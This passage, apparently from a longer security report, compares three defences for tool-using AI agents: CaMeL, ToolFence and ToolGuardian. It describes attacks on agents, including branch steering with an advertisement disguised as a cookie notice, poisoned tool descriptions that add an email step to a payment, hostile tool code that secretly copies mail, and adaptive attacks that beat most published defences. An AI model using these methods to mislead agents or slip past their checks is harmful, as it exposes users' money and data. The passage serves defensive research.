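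The planner in this design never sees the screen, so it has to write instructions for every situation it can foresee. A typical plan contains about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. At each branch, one quarantined model call describes the screen and another checks whether the description matches a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

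An attacker can therefore choose a branch by making its condition appear true. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their main example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's website. The attacker injects no instructions, and the agent does only what the plan allows.

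The attack worked when the agent had no additional defence. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code stopped it for one type of advertisement but not another. A second, independent model used to confirm what was on the screen could not reliably tell false notices from real ones without also disrupting legitimate tasks. Another attack, which altered an advertisement's pixels, got past both checks.

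Foerster and colleagues describe an attacker who can predict plans as a worst case, but the steps for handling a cookie notice are easy to predict. They improved task completion by giving the planner standard routines for common situations, and the routine for cookie notices appears in nearly every plan. Redirecting a bank transfer would be harder, because the attacker would have to deceive the quarantined model several times at the right points in a specific plan.

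The experiments left out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The results therefore do not show that branch steering would defeat policies on an ordinary tool such as `send_email`, whose recipient the interpreter can inspect.

The extension retained "up to 57%" of the undefended performance of strong models, but that figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On that basis, the protected agent completed 62 of the 109 automatically checked tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With one attempt, it completed 31, or 28%.

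### When the attacker supplies the tool

The planner needs a description of each available tool. If the host passes along the suppliers' own descriptions, a hostile supplier can send text directly to the one model that CaMeL trusts. In a banking agent example from *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a poisoned description of a backup tool leads the planner to add an email step to a money transfer, even though the plan never uses the backup tool.

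If the description of `clean_text` again contained the false rule about sending summaries to its developer, the planner might write the developer's address into the program. The interpreter would treat the address as trusted because it would appear to come from the plan rather than a document.

Li and colleagues' re-runs are consistent with this weakness. On MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned descriptions, attacks against CaMeL succeeded 12.3% of the time with Qwen3-max and 14.4% with Llama 3.3 70B, whereas none had succeeded on AgentDojo. CaMeL still reduced the MCPTox rates, which were 38.1% and 42.3% without it. A host could reduce the risk further by having a trusted party write or review the descriptions before the planner sees them.

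The same problem arises when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that an agent can copy a value from a tool's output into the instructions it writes for a second agent. The second agent's planner then receives the attacker's text as part of a trusted request, even if CaMeL protects each agent individually. The paper proposes passing such values separately from the instructions, with their labels attached.

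CaMeL does not protect against hostile code inside a tool. Its interpreter can check the arguments it passes to the tool and label the output, but it does not monitor what the tool's code does in between. If the assistant had used postmark-mcp, the interpreter would have approved a message to Ann, and the tool's code would then have added the blind copy. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, CaMeL constrains aₜ, but the tool's supplier controls h.

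*MindGuard* (2025) defends against poisoned tool descriptions but deliberately excludes hostile code. It assumes that a malicious tool does no harm when it runs, on the grounds that permission systems would readily detect such behaviour. The postmark-mcp theft is a counterexample, because it worked by sending mail, which the tool's users had permitted.

### ToolFence checks the arguments

ToolFence keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which one model reads everything and may be fooled, and checks each call the model proposes. It assumes an attacker who can write tool outputs, web pages, files and tool descriptions, but cannot change the model, the user's request or the controller that checks the calls.

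Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It receives only the request and the host's reviewed list of tools, so a supplier's tool description can't grant a permission. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and specifies where each sensitive argument must come from. An argument may have to match a value in the user's request exactly, or appear in the output of a particular tool.

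The office assistant would be allowed to send one email, to Ann's address in the contacts. If the planted text in the report caused the model to use another address, the controller would compare the two addresses and refuse the call. This comparison involves no language model, so clever wording cannot affect it. If the agent needs a step that is not on the list, such as fetching the web page with the final figures, an isolated language model reviews the proposed call and may add a permission.

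Li and colleagues tested the argument checks and the reviewer by removing each in turn. On a benchmark that mixes planted text with poisoned memories, attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 5.1% of the time with the full system and 24.0% without the argument checks. When they removed the reviewer instead, attack success barely changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

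No attack succeeded against ToolFence on AgentDojo with any of four models, and the completion rate for Qwen3-max fell by only two percentage points. On MCPTox, attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time with Qwen3-max and 7.2% with Llama 3.3 70B, about half as often as they did against CaMeL. ToolFence increased running time by 63%, far less than CaMeL did.

The defence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attackers spread their text over several records until a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. These attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. The reviewer sometimes approved overly broad permissions, which shows that this part of the system still depends on a model's judgment.

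In a separate test of 285 unauthorised calls, the full set of checks let five through. In all five, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. Checking a payment against the user's request can't protect a user who has already been deceived.

ToolFence shares CaMeL's limitation in defending against hostile code. A call to postmark-mcp with Ann's address would match its permission exactly. A hostile tool could also supply the value that the controller checks against. If a malicious contacts tool returned a false address for Ann, that address would appear in the output of the correct tool.

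### ToolGuardian tests the tool

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the code of one or more tools, gives them harmless-looking descriptions, and may hide behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. The attacker does not control the operating system, the model or ToolGuardian itself.

The system collects up to four kinds of evidence about a tool. It reads the description, records the tool's requests to the operating system, runs the tool with simulated outside services to see what it does, and analyses the source code if available. It then converts the evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool contacts a server its description doesn't mention", and applies written logical rules to them to decide whether to reject the tool, restrict it, admit it with a warning or admit it freely.

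Ravindran and Deochake tested their logical rules on eight honest tools and eight malicious ones that kept the descriptions of real honest tools.

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected | Honest tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Also operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Also behaviour in a simulated environment | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Also source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

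Descriptions alone were useless because honest and malicious tools shared them. Watching the tools run helped most. The source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also showed that some honest tools could run commands or capture the screen, which the rules treated as too dangerous. The honest tools that passed in the last three rows were all admitted with restrictions. With 16 tools, one different decision changes the overall accuracy by about six percentage points.

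A second stage checks each call against the user's task and the calls before it. For example, a database tool and a GitHub tool may both be benign and acceptable on their own, but this stage's rules can block the agent from reading private records and then updating an outside project. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists such combinations of individually permitted flows among the risks that CaMeL leaves open.

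ToolGuardian classified all 20 test scenarios correctly at this stage. So did two alternatives that used the same facts, one with hand-coded checks and one with a language model. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that the rules work as intended. In a more informative test, they removed the rules about combinations from the hand-coded version, which then wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios.

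Prompt injection is outside ToolGuardian's scope unless it leads to unsafe behaviour by a tool. An email to the wrong recipient could be a borderline case, because the tool would work correctly and the task would permit sending mail. ToolGuardian may also miss behaviour that its tests do not trigger, as the runtime audit in the ETUDE experiment did. If a tool runs on the supplier's own computers, ToolGuardian would not have access to its source code or its requests to the operating system.

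Running the tool against a simulated mail service might have caught postmark-mcp, because the service would have received a blind copy that the tool's description did not mention. But the rules would have to compare recipients. A rule that checked only which servers the tool contacted would have missed the copy, because it went through Postmark, as expected.

The three designs protect against different attackers.

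| What the attacker writes | CaMeL | ToolFence | ToolGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document or web page | Can't add steps to the plan, but can falsify values if policies are missing | Can't change a checked argument, but may mislead the reviewer | In scope only if a tool then behaves unsafely |
| A tool's description | May influence the planner | Can't grant permissions, but some attacks succeed | Counts as an unverified claim |
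| A tool's code | Runs outside the interpreter | Runs outside the controller's checks | Main target, limited by what the tests reveal |

ToolFence and ToolGuardian could complement each other because ToolFence depends on a list of reviewed tools and ToolGuardian is a way to review them. Each approved tool would then need to stay the same, which the host could enforce by tying its approval to a hash of the exact code. Neither paper tests the combination, and it could have the drawbacks of both, since ToolGuardian restricts honest tools and ToolFence sometimes refuses legitimate steps.

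### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can address the right kind of attacker and still underestimate how hard that attacker will try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model break its rules. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

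| Type of defence | Example | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that remind the model of its task | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model to ignore planted instructions | Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Detectors did little better. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors tested and 71% against the fourth. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. Collectively, they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

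CaMeL was not among these defences, and several of its authors also worked on the study. The defences all depend on a model or classifier recognising something suspicious. *NOMOS* (2026) compares such defences with a gate that checks every tool call against written rules. Against one fixed attack on part of AgentDojo, two kinds of reminder to the model reduced the attack's success rate from 46.5% to 36.5% and 31.9%, and the gate reduced it to zero. When there was no attack, the gate lowered task completion by 8.3 percentage points.

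An attacker cannot get past a fixed rule by rewording an attack, but an adaptive attacker can look for a harmful action that the rule allows. Branch steering does this against CaMeL's basic design. In ToolFence, the obvious target is the reviewer, which is a language model. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence mainly with standard attack texts, and AgentLAB's attackers prepared theirs in advance, so the results do not show how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it. The same doubt applies to ToolGuardian's results, because nobody revised its eight malicious tools after they failed its tests.

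Nasr and colleagues tested defences against a worst-case attacker with ample computing power. Their stated aim was to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their results do not measure everyday risk. They accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. The attacks found so far on the public web and in skill registries are often crude, so a detector that an expert can defeat may still stop much of what an ordinary user encounters.

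Adapting an attack to a defence can be cheap. GRAFT tuned a tool description for a few cents, and text that works against the attacker's own copy of a product may also work against other customers' copies. Someone deciding whether to switch on a detector can reasonably go by everyday risk. A bank deciding whether its agent may make payments without approval should plan for the worst case, because the money from a successful attack would easily justify the effort.
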